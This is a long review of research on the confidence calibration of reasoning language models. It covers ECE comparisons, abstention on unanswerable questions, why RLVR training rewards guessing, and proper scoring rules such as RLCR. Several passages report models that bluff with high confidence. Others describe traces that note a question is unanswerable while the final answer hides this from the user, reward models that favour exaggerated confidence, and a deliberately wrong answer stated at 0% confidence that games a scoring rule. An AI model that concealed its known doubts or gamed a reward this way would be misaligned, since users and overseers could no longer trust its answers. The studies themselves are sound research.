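Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical scores to three decimal places throughout the published main results. They are different models, so one set of scores is probably a mistake. Without that set, the reasoning models would still win 27 of 30 comparisons. But if the Qwen3 scores are the wrong ones, the study loses its cleanest comparison, between the same model with thinking switched on and off.

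Higher accuracy can't explain why reasoning models were better calibrated on trivia. On TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 73% right and its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got 72%, but their ECEs were 0.04 and 0.13. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels. The reasoning model used more of the scale, although it rarely gave a confidence below 55%. In another pair, the reasoning model was 7 points less accurate on a harder set of trivia but still had better ECE and AUROC.

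*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger improvements in ECE on hard mathematics, but higher accuracy accounts for most of them. The paper compares ordinary models with two kinds of reasoning model. Some, like R1-Distill-Qwen, learn by imitating traces that a stronger model wrote. Others, like DeepSeek-R1, go through reinforcement learning. Skywork-32B is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with reinforcement learning added. The table gives results on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, which each model attempted five times. The last column is accuracy plus ECE. This sum equals a model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level it uses, and is higher than its average confidence if the model is underconfident at some levels.

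| Model | Type | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 10% | 0.75 | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 66% | 0.24 | 90% |
| Skywork-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 51% | 0.18 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 23% | 0.57 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 68% | 0.14 | 82% |

R1-Distill-Qwen was no less confident than the ordinary model, but its ECE was about a third as large because it solved nearly seven times as many problems. DeepSeek-R1's lower ECE than DeepSeek-V3's also came from accuracy, since their average confidence was almost the same. Yang and colleagues warned about this effect, in which a more accurate model looks better calibrated without having changed how it states confidence. Skywork is an exception, because it solved fewer problems than R1-Distill-Qwen and its confidence was lower by an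 even larger margin.

The reasoning models did become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the same problems, AUROC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5, 0.81 for R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.93 for Skywork. There are also signs of better calibration outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 69% right with an average confidence of about 77%, by the same calculation, while DeepSeek-V3 got 49% right with an average confidence of about 84%. Higher accuracy alone would not explain R1's lower confidence.

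### Why obscure facts are different

Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on factual questions, and they got opposite results.

| Question set | Tested by | Reasoning model's accuracy | Ordinary model's ECE | Reasoning model's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yoon and colleagues | 73% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| NonambigQA | Yoon and colleagues | 49% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
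| FreshQA | Zeng and colleagues | 36% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| SimpleQA | Zeng and colleagues | 7% | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The two teams asked for confidence in different ways, but this probably doesn't explain why their results differ. R1-Distill-Qwen rarely assessed its own confidence, so Yoon and colleagues wrote the opening words of such an assessment for it to continue. When they removed the assessment, the model's ECE was 0.06 on TriviaQA and 0.19 on NonambigQA, still far below the ordinary model's. Zeng and colleagues tried three prompts, and with each one the reasoning model had the worse ECE on both of their datasets.

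Question difficulty is a better explanation. Reasoning was associated with better calibration on the sets where the model got about half or more of the answers right, and with worse calibration on the two where it got about a third or fewer. Four sets are too few to settle this, especially as FreshQA also contains questions with false premises. But Xi and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the stated confidence of the reasoning model they tested was far worse calibrated on SimpleQA than on trivia.

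Difficulty can't fully explain this either, because the AIME problems were also very hard for the ordinary models, and reasoning reduced ECE a great deal there. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem by thinking, but not an obscure person's date of birth that it never learned. Reasoning accordingly added little on SimpleQA, where R1-Distill-Qwen's accuracy was only 2 points higher than Qwen2.5's. R1-Distill-Qwen was badly overconfident because it seldom stated less than 55% confidence, although 93% of its answers were wrong.

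The models could decline to answer, and ordinary models did so far more often, so the ECE figures for SimpleQA and FreshQA cover different questions for different models. Zeng and colleagues therefore also compared the models on the questions that both reasoning and ordinary models had answered. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B had almost the same accuracy on these (17.5% and 17.4%), but the reasoning model's ECE was 0.64 and the ordinary model's was 0.59. With reinforcement learning added, the ECE was 0.60. For the 14-billion-parameter models, the gap was wider and reinforcement learning barely reduced it.

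The much larger DeepSeek models gave the opposite result. On the factual questions that both answered, DeepSeek-R1 got 35% right with an ECE of 0.32, while DeepSeek-V3 got 28% right with an ECE of 0.50. R1's average confidence was about 66%, compared with V3's 77%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that size and reinforcement learning both matter, but they had no large model trained only by imitation, so their comparison can't separate the two. R1's training also differed from V3's in ways other than reinforcement learning, and those differences may have contributed. Still, the DeepSeek results show that reasoning models aren't always worse calibrated on obscure facts.

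### What the reasoning contributes

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning itself improves calibration. They cut each trace at eleven points, from start to end, and made the model give its answer and confidence at each one. They used trivia questions because accuracy on them changes little as the trace goes on. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along the trace on nearly every score. The ordinary models, which also reasoned step by step but more briefly, usually showed no trend, and a few of their scores got worse.

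In one of their examples, the right answer was the Athenian reformer Cleisthenes, and R1-Distill-Qwen had it at every point in its trace. Its confidence rose after it recalled that he had created the Council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles as an alternative, and rose again when it rejected Pericles.

Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of the trace mattered by having another model edit R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, then asking R1-Distill-Qwen to answer again from the edited versions. Removing the alternatives, second thoughts and changes of direction left only the argument for the final answer. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 73%, but ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.16, about the same as with no trace. On NonambigQA, ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.34. The model seems to have no reason for doubt when its trace argues for only one answer.

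Removing words such as "maybe" and "I think" from the reasoning traces worsened calibration on TriviaQA, raising ECE to 0.11, but improved AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84. Without these words, the model gave nearly all its answers either 95% or 65% confidence. These levels were too high overall, but they separated right answers from wrong ones well. The edited traces would therefore have been more useful to an overseer who only wanted to know which answers to check.

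Ordinary models can get similar benefits without any new training. Yoon and colleagues showed three of them three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and asked them to reason in the same way. All three became better calibrated on both sets of trivia. GLM-4-32B changed the most. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.15 to 0.03, while its accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. So how a model reasons may matter more for calibration than whether its developers trained it to reason. Asking a model for a few steps of working doesn't necessarily make it weigh alternatives, which is what helped here.

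### Giving a model more time to think

Calibration may improve as a trace goes on, but extending finished traces did not reliably improve it in tests by Yoon and colleagues. They added the word "Wait" to the end of the traces, which makes a model keep thinking. They suggest that the quality of the thinking matters more than the quantity.

To learn what extra thinking does, researchers need to give the same model the same questions with different limits on its reasoning. Comparing a model's naturally long traces with its short ones doesn't isolate that effect, because models tend to write more when a problem is hard. On science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower confidence. ECE was roughly flat for traces up to 10,000 tokens and rose slightly beyond that for the smaller models.

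In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning on five sets of questions. They conclude that models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply, but averaged over both models, more reasoning generally brought higher accuracy and lower expected calibration error (ECE). On graduate-level science, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, little changed. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

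The evidence for growing overconfidence comes from SimpleQA and from a separate analysis of the questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. On those questions, o3-mini's ECE rose by 7 points from low to high reasoning, and Claude's rose by 2. Because accuracy on these questions is zero, ECE equals the model's average confidence, so both models became more confident in wrong answers. This is worrying for an overseer because more thinking won't fix these errors. But the analysis leaves out every question that extra thinking corrected, so it can't show whether extra thinking makes calibration worse overall. If confidence also rose on the questions that a model got right throughout, its calibration on those questions would have improved.

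Mei and colleagues had more success using the extra computation to review the model's reasoning. They gave a model's trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws and state its confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA. A request to reconsider that didn't mention flaws made average calibration slightly worse. Claude became more overconfident after the review, and the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled, so the method needs testing on each model.

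Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, but they measured how well a model could guess scientists' confidence, rather than how well it judged its own answers. They took 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, removed the confidence label scientists had given each one, and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess whether it was low, medium, high or very high. A model might guess labels that are too high while being quite uncertain about its guesses.

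With no reasoning, Gemini guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly. A short trace of 64 to 192 tokens raised this to as much as 45.0%, but accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and was back at 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, the early gain amounts to ten more correct guesses, which could easily be chance. Gemini's ratings exceeded the scientists' by an average of 6% without reasoning and 21% with 384 tokens. On a second test, about whether substances cause cancer, the excess rose from 16% to 36%. These increases came early in a very long range of trace lengths, so they are evidence that a little reasoning inflated the ratings, but weaker evidence that each further increase in reasoning inflated them more.

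Letting the model search the web had a far larger effect, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that the models lack information more than reasoning, which would also fit the results on SimpleQA. However, the reports the statements come from are public and print the confidence label right after each statement, so the model may have just looked up the answers.

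*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues most directly that longer reasoning harms calibration, but it has the weakest evidence. It proposes that a model commits to an answer early and then writes reasoning that agrees with it, so its confidence would grow with the length of the trace while its accuracy stayed the same. The study tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small non-reasoning model, with 47 trick questions. It varied the prompt, from "answer directly" to a request to explore several approaches and check the work, rather than setting a token limit.

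| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 49 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73% | 25 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65% | 34 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 74% | 25 points | 0.015 |

These ECE figures can't be right if they come from the same answers as the other columns, because ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. A gap of 49 points means an ECE of at least 0.49, not 0.044. Adding the accuracy and the gap gives an average confidence between 95% and 99% for every prompt, so heavy reasoning halved the model's overconfidence by raising its accuracy.

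Even these figures are weak evidence, because only 574 of the study's 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that this may have left out the cases where the model was least sure. They also ran the study's larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning. Early commitment may well be a real problem, and it would fit Yoon and colleagues' finding that one-sided traces produce overconfidence, but this experiment doesn't show that longer reasoning makes it worse.

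These studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Overconfidence falls where extra thinking corrects many errors, as on graduate-level science, but confidence can rise even where it corrects few, as on SimpleQA. Someone choosing a reasoning limit for a model should compare calibration at several limits on their own questions and look separately at the answers that stay wrong.

### Questions that have no answer

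Some questions have no right answer for a model to be confident about. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of the dog's weight, and asks how much to give without saying what the dog weighs. A good reply would point out that the weight is missing. The benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, questions nobody knows the answer to, and mathematics problems from which the researchers removed essential information. It counts a reply as an abstention if the model says it doesn't know, expresses uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question.

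Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained from unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning models did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on, and they often invented the missing information. Raising one model's token limit from 512 to 4,096 improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but it abstained no more often on one set of questions and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

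The traces often contained more doubt than the final answers. A model would write that something was missing and then answer as if it weren't. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* likewise describes reasoning models that register internally that a question can't be solved but don't tell the user. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models. This suggests that the problem is partly a habit of answering rather than an inability to notice the flaw, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness.

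These results rely on an automatic judge to identify abstentions, and it agreed with human markers 88% of the time. Both reasoning models in the main comparison learned largely by imitating traces from stronger models, so the 24% figure may not apply to models trained in other ways. But Kirichenko and colleagues also found that abstention fell after the RLVR stage in a separate series of models.

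Zeng and colleagues found the same reluctance to abstain on questions that do have answers. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, Qwen2.5-32B declined to answer 2,492 times, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 76 times and Skywork-32B 63 times. R1-Distill-Qwen correctly answered only 3.7% of the questions that Qwen2.5 had declined, with an average confidence of about 75%. DeepSeek-R1 also declined less often than DeepSeek-V3 (81 times against 480), but it correctly answered 11.4% of the questions that V3 had declined, with an average confidence of about 48%. That confidence is still far too high, but an overseer would at least see that the answers were doubtful.

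A reasoning model can also abstain more often than an ordinary one. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by OpenAI researchers in which o1 was better calibrated than the ordinary model GPT-4o on factual questions and declined to answer more of them. They suggest that open-source reasoning models' reluctance to decline may come from a weakness in how developers train them.

### Recent commercial models when confidence counts

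Newer commercial models are more accurate, but the available figures suggest they are still overconfident. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were both overconfident at the confidence value they used most. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the developers' reports they checked.

RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, includes confidence in the score. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. For each case, a model gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A right diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000,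 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand over to a human. The lab's researchers also found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. Open-weight models and models built for medicine were the worst at declining. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

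The score combines accuracy and confidence, so 758 points can't show how well calibrated Claude is. The maximum is 2,000 points for 200 cases, or 10 per case. A model that claimed full confidence in every case and got 138 right and 62 wrong would score 760. It would be overconfident by 31 percentage points, and its confidence would be the same whether it was right or wrong.

The scoring may even reward exaggeration. Suppose that a diagnosis given with half the maximum confidence gains or loses 5 points instead of 10. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then expect to gain 1 point by stating half confidence (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5) and 2 points by claiming full confidence. Claiming full confidence would score best whenever the model was more likely right than wrong, and declining would score best whenever it was more likely wrong. A test with such a rule would measure how well a model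 separates diagnoses that are more likely right from those that are more likely wrong. That is useful for deciding which scans a radiologist must read, but a radiologist who wants to know whether a diagnosis is 60% or 95% likely to be right would also need the calibration figures.

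## Why does training for correct answers produce overconfidence?

RLVR gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model does better by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. The reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is, so "7 March, but I'm only 1% sure" earns as much as "definitely 7 March".

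The incentive to guess explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model is overconfident. A model could guess every time and still say how uncertain each guess was. Because the reward ignores stated confidence, it gives the model no reason to report its confidence accurately or to exaggerate it.

### How training discourages "I don't know"

Suppose a model attempts a question sixteen times during training and gets it right twice, gets it wrong six times, and says "I don't know" eight times. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 2/16, or 0.125. The right answers score 0.875 above that average, so training makes them more likely. The wrong answers and the "I don't know" answers both score 0.125 below it, so training discourages them equally. If none of the sixteen attempts is right, they all score the average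 and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore discourages abstaining on questions the model sometimes gets right, but the habit of answering may spread to questions it can't answer. This would fit Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that abstention fell after an RLVR stage.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the tests developers use to compare models create the same incentive. They prove that if a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it below a fair answer that contains invented facts. A model that abstains when uncertain will therefore score below an otherwise identical one that guesses, so developers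 who want to top the leaderboards will end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors start in pretraining, before any reward, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the usual grading discourages that. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

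They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each test question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. Testing a model at several thresholds would show whether it abstains at the right times, without asking it for a number. A later version in the journal *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), keeps the argument. In it, Kalai and colleagues call tests that state their penalties "open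 rubric" evaluations, and suggest adapting existing benchmarks in this way because specialised hallucination tests rarely make it onto leaderboards.

The proof is sound, but it describes an ideal test-taker. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules to see whether bluffing fell. Co-author Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The argument applies more directly to RLVR than to benchmarks, because in RLVR the grading rule is the training reward.

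### Can better incentives fix it?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that changing incentives can't remove hallucination. In their view, a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, only continues text plausibly and has no internal record of what it knows, so it can't tell when to abstain, however much its developers reward abstention. As evidence, they cite their own experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails the check. They report that this stopped every false answer.

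The experiments don't support such a strong conclusion. A program that can look up the facts would catch false answers whatever caused them, so its success doesn't show that incentives would fail. The models' self-predictions in Kadavath et al. and the probes in Xi et al. also contradict the claim that models have no usable signal of their own ignorance. A transformer doesn't need a special mechanism to abstain either, since "I don't know" is just more text. Ackermann and Emanuilov are more persuasive when they argue that a model learns abstention as a pattern like any other. If so, it may fail to abstain on questions unlike those in its training.

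Ackermann and Emanuilov disagree with Kalai and colleagues partly about whether the goal is to eliminate hallucinations or to reduce them. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that incentives may make guesses less frequent. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a fixed database and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but few people would want it as a general assistant. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position between them, in which some errors are unavoidable and grading that rewards guesses adds more. This view seems the most plausible, though nobody in this exchange has measured how many errors each cause produces.

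### Why rewards push probabilities towards 1

The incentive to guess concerns whether a model answers. A separate argument explains why its token probabilities become too high. Suppose that, among questions that look alike to a model, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Let *q* be the probability the model gives to A. Pretraining minimises a penalty called log loss, which in this case averages

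−0.7 × ln *q* − 0.3 × ln(1 − *q*)

and is lowest when *q* is 0.7. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model that minimises it has calibrated probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, uses the same penalty. Under a reward of 1 or 0, however, the average reward is

0.7 × *q* + 0.3 × (1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4 × *q*

which is highest when *q* is 1. Always choosing A is the best way to be right, but anyone who reads *q* as the model's confidence will see 100% for an answer that is wrong 30% of the time.

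In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make this argument about PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, and extend it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO's objective depends only on how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so it doesn't tie either probability to how often the response is right. The argument covers token probabilities, not the confidence a model states when asked, but the reward affects stated confidence too. In Damani and colleagues' comparison, stated confidence was far better calibrated when the reward penalized misstating it.

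The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often each was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found a similar pattern in three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Even pretrained models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. Later training therefore seems able to damage a model's initial calibration, but neither comparison tested RLVR.

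### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward overconfidence directly, because its reward comes from a model that reads the whole response, including any stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on pairs of responses that people had labelled as better or worse. They compared the rewards for the same response with a high or a low confidence score attached. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence version, even when the response was the worse one in its pair.

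This is good experimental evidence that reward models can encourage exaggeration, but weaker evidence about what made any particular chatbot overconfident. Leng and colleagues call it only a potential explanation. RLVR avoids the bias, but a reasoning model can still acquire it if its developer also uses a preference-based reward model, as DeepSeek did for R1.

### What RLVR does to the probability of a decision

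Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026). They trained three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on either 500 common-sense questions or 500 decisions about whether a prompt was safe. They fine-tuned one version of each model on the right answers and trained another using RLVR with the GRPO algorithm. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its decision token, such as "Safe" or "B". They tested the models on the same two kinds of task and on two question sets that were not used in training. The table averages the results over all three sizes and all four tests.

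| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| RLVR | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| RLVR with the repair described below | 86.3% | 0.085 |

The models were extremely overconfident both before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but RLVR did not make their calibration worse. Their expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5 points because their accuracy rose by 6. Adding accuracy to ECE suggests that their average confidence was about 98% before RLVR and 99% after it.

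To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues had the untrained versions answer each training question 64 times. Depending on the model and task, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in between 95% and nearly 100% of attempts, whether or not the decision was right. There were therefore almost no moderately confident attempts for reinforcement learning to make more likely.

They then replaced the model's trace with a trace from a different question that had reached a different answer. The model switched to the borrowed trace's answer at least 92% of the time, and still gave it a probability close to 1. That probability can't have reflected an assessment of the original question, because the trace was about another one. The decision token only copies the trace's conclusion, which fits Welch and colleagues' finding that hiding the answer where it appears in the trace makes the answer's probability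 more informative.

The comparison favored supervised fine-tuning because the supervised models answered without a reasoning trace, so their decision token had no written conclusion to copy. Their better calibration may come as much from answering directly as from the training method.

The fix trains the decision token separately from the rest of the response. Training moves the token's probability towards 1 if the decision was correct; if it was wrong, training moves the probabilities towards an even split among the options, so that the model becomes less sure without contradicting its trace. ECE fell by as much as 8.4 points compared with ordinary RLVR (the abstract gives 9), and accuracy was about the same on average.

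Even a model that learned these targets perfectly would be somewhat overconfident. If decisions of a certain kind have two options and are right 80% of the time, the targets average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is 10 points too high. With five options, the average is 0.84. Moving the probability towards 0 after a wrong decision would remove this bias, but the model might then choose an option other than the one its trace supports.

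### Restoring confidence with supervised training

Xie and colleagues tried supervised training after reinforcement learning. They started with Qwen3-4B, which they say had already been trained with GRPO, and gave separate copies more GRPO, DPO or supervised fine-tuning on the same data. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer labels on four classification tasks, and by the probability of "yes" when the model checked its own answer on three other tests. These are the averages over all seven tests.

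| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| More GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |

Supervised training clearly worked best. On the mathematics and trivia tests, the model learned from its own correct answers, which helped preserve its skills. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 92.5% to 94.6%. When it learned from the dataset's solutions instead, its accuracy fell to 83.1%.

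Supervised training also made the model's confidence more useful for choosing which questions needed extra help. In one test, the model looked up a document whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. As released, the model gave confidences that were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased lookups from 25% of questions to 31%. After supervised training, the same change increased lookups from 2% to 84%, so someone could use the threshold to control how many questions the model looked up. However, the training data covered all seven tasks and included practice at judging answers, so the results don't show whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar questions.

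On average, GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged and lowered ECE, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that both GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. DPO also improved ECE but lowered AUROC. PPO appears only in the theory. The experiment also can't show that reinforcement learning created the overconfidence, because the starting model had already undergone reinforcement learning. A direct test would measure a calibrated pretrained model before and after RLVR alone. Xie's and Yaldiz's experiments do show that further RLVR fails to remove overconfidence in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but not whether the same is true of much larger models.

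Not every released model was overconfident, either. Xie and colleagues also tested GLM-4-9B without further training, and its ECE was only 0.016 to 0.086 on the four classification tasks. Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google, had an ECE of 0.154 to 0.357 on the same tasks. The two models differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap.

### Where useful confidence survives

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, examined token probabilities at different points in the response, not just the final answer. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct traces, RLVR, and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to each token.

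They measured confidence by how strongly the model favours a few possible next tokens. Before the model reasoned, they used this measure to predict which problems it would solve. After it reasoned, they averaged the measure over each trace and tested whether a majority vote among the most confident 10% of traces beat a vote among all of them.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all traces vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
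|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes confidence before reasoning unreliable. But an AUROC of 0.320 means the model tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. Reversing the ranking would give 0.680, better than any other model in the table, although users would need marked answers to know to reverse it. The measure also uses only the response's first token, so it may reflect how predictably the model begins its traces more than any judgement of the problem.

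Confidence after reasoning was most useful with RLVR. Right and wrong traces started with similar confidence, but once the model had committed to an approach, the right ones became noticeably more confident. With on-policy distillation, the wrong traces eventually became more confident, which explains why selecting confident traces hurt accuracy. When the most confident 5% of RLVR traces voted on the answer, accuracy was 63.5% if confidence was measured over only the last 40% of each trace, and 60.1% if it was measured over the whole trace. Li and colleagues chose the last 40% by studying AIME 2024, one of their four test sets. This doesn't explain the gain, since accuracy on AIME 2024 fell and most of the improvement came from AIME 2025. But each of those sets has only 30 problems, so the gain could be partly luck.

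These results measure discrimination rather than calibration, and only for one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. But they suggest that a model's token probabilities still differ between good and bad reasoning after RLVR, even if the probability of the final answer doesn't show it. A user who sees only the text can't benefit from that difference unless the model also learns to state it.

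## How can a model be rewarded for stating calibrated confidence?

For reinforcement learning to teach calibrated confidence, the reward has to depend on the confidence a model states, and it has to be highest on average when the model states its true probability of being right. Some reasonable-looking penalties don't meet this condition. Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be right, and the penalty is the gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Stating 90% then gives a penalty of 0.1 if the answer is right and 0.9 if it is wrong, which averages 0.34. The average penalty is 0.42 for stating the true 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model does best by claiming to be certain.

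### Proper scoring rules

Squaring the gap removes the incentive to exaggerate, because the squared gap is the Brier penalty, a proper scoring rule. The log score, or log loss, is another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −ln *q* when an answer with confidence *q* is right and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong. These are the average penalties for the answer that is 70% likely to be right.

| Stated confidence | Gap | Squared gap | Log score |
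|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | **0.21** | **0.61** |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | **0.30** | 0.30 | Infinite |

For an answer that is right with probability *p*, the average squared gap is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term reflects how uncertain the answer is, and the model can't avoid it. The second term is the penalty for misstating confidence. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, and it is the same whether the model overstates or understates its confidence by a given amount. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily. Its penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, while the squared gap never exceeds 1.

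To use either rule, a program only has to check whether each answer is right; it doesn't need to know *p*. Over many attempts, the model loses reward if its confidence is consistently too high or too low. Supervised training, by contrast, needs an estimate of *p* for the model to imitate, so errors in the estimate become errors in the model's confidence.

A scoring rule can't be the whole reward, though. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence in it receives no penalty under either rule, because its stated confidence is accurate.

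### How RLCR works

Damani and colleagues combine the squared gap with a reward for being right, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1, each in its own pair of tags. For questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, they instruct the model to give specific doubts and any other approach that might lead to a different answer, but not to suggest corrections.

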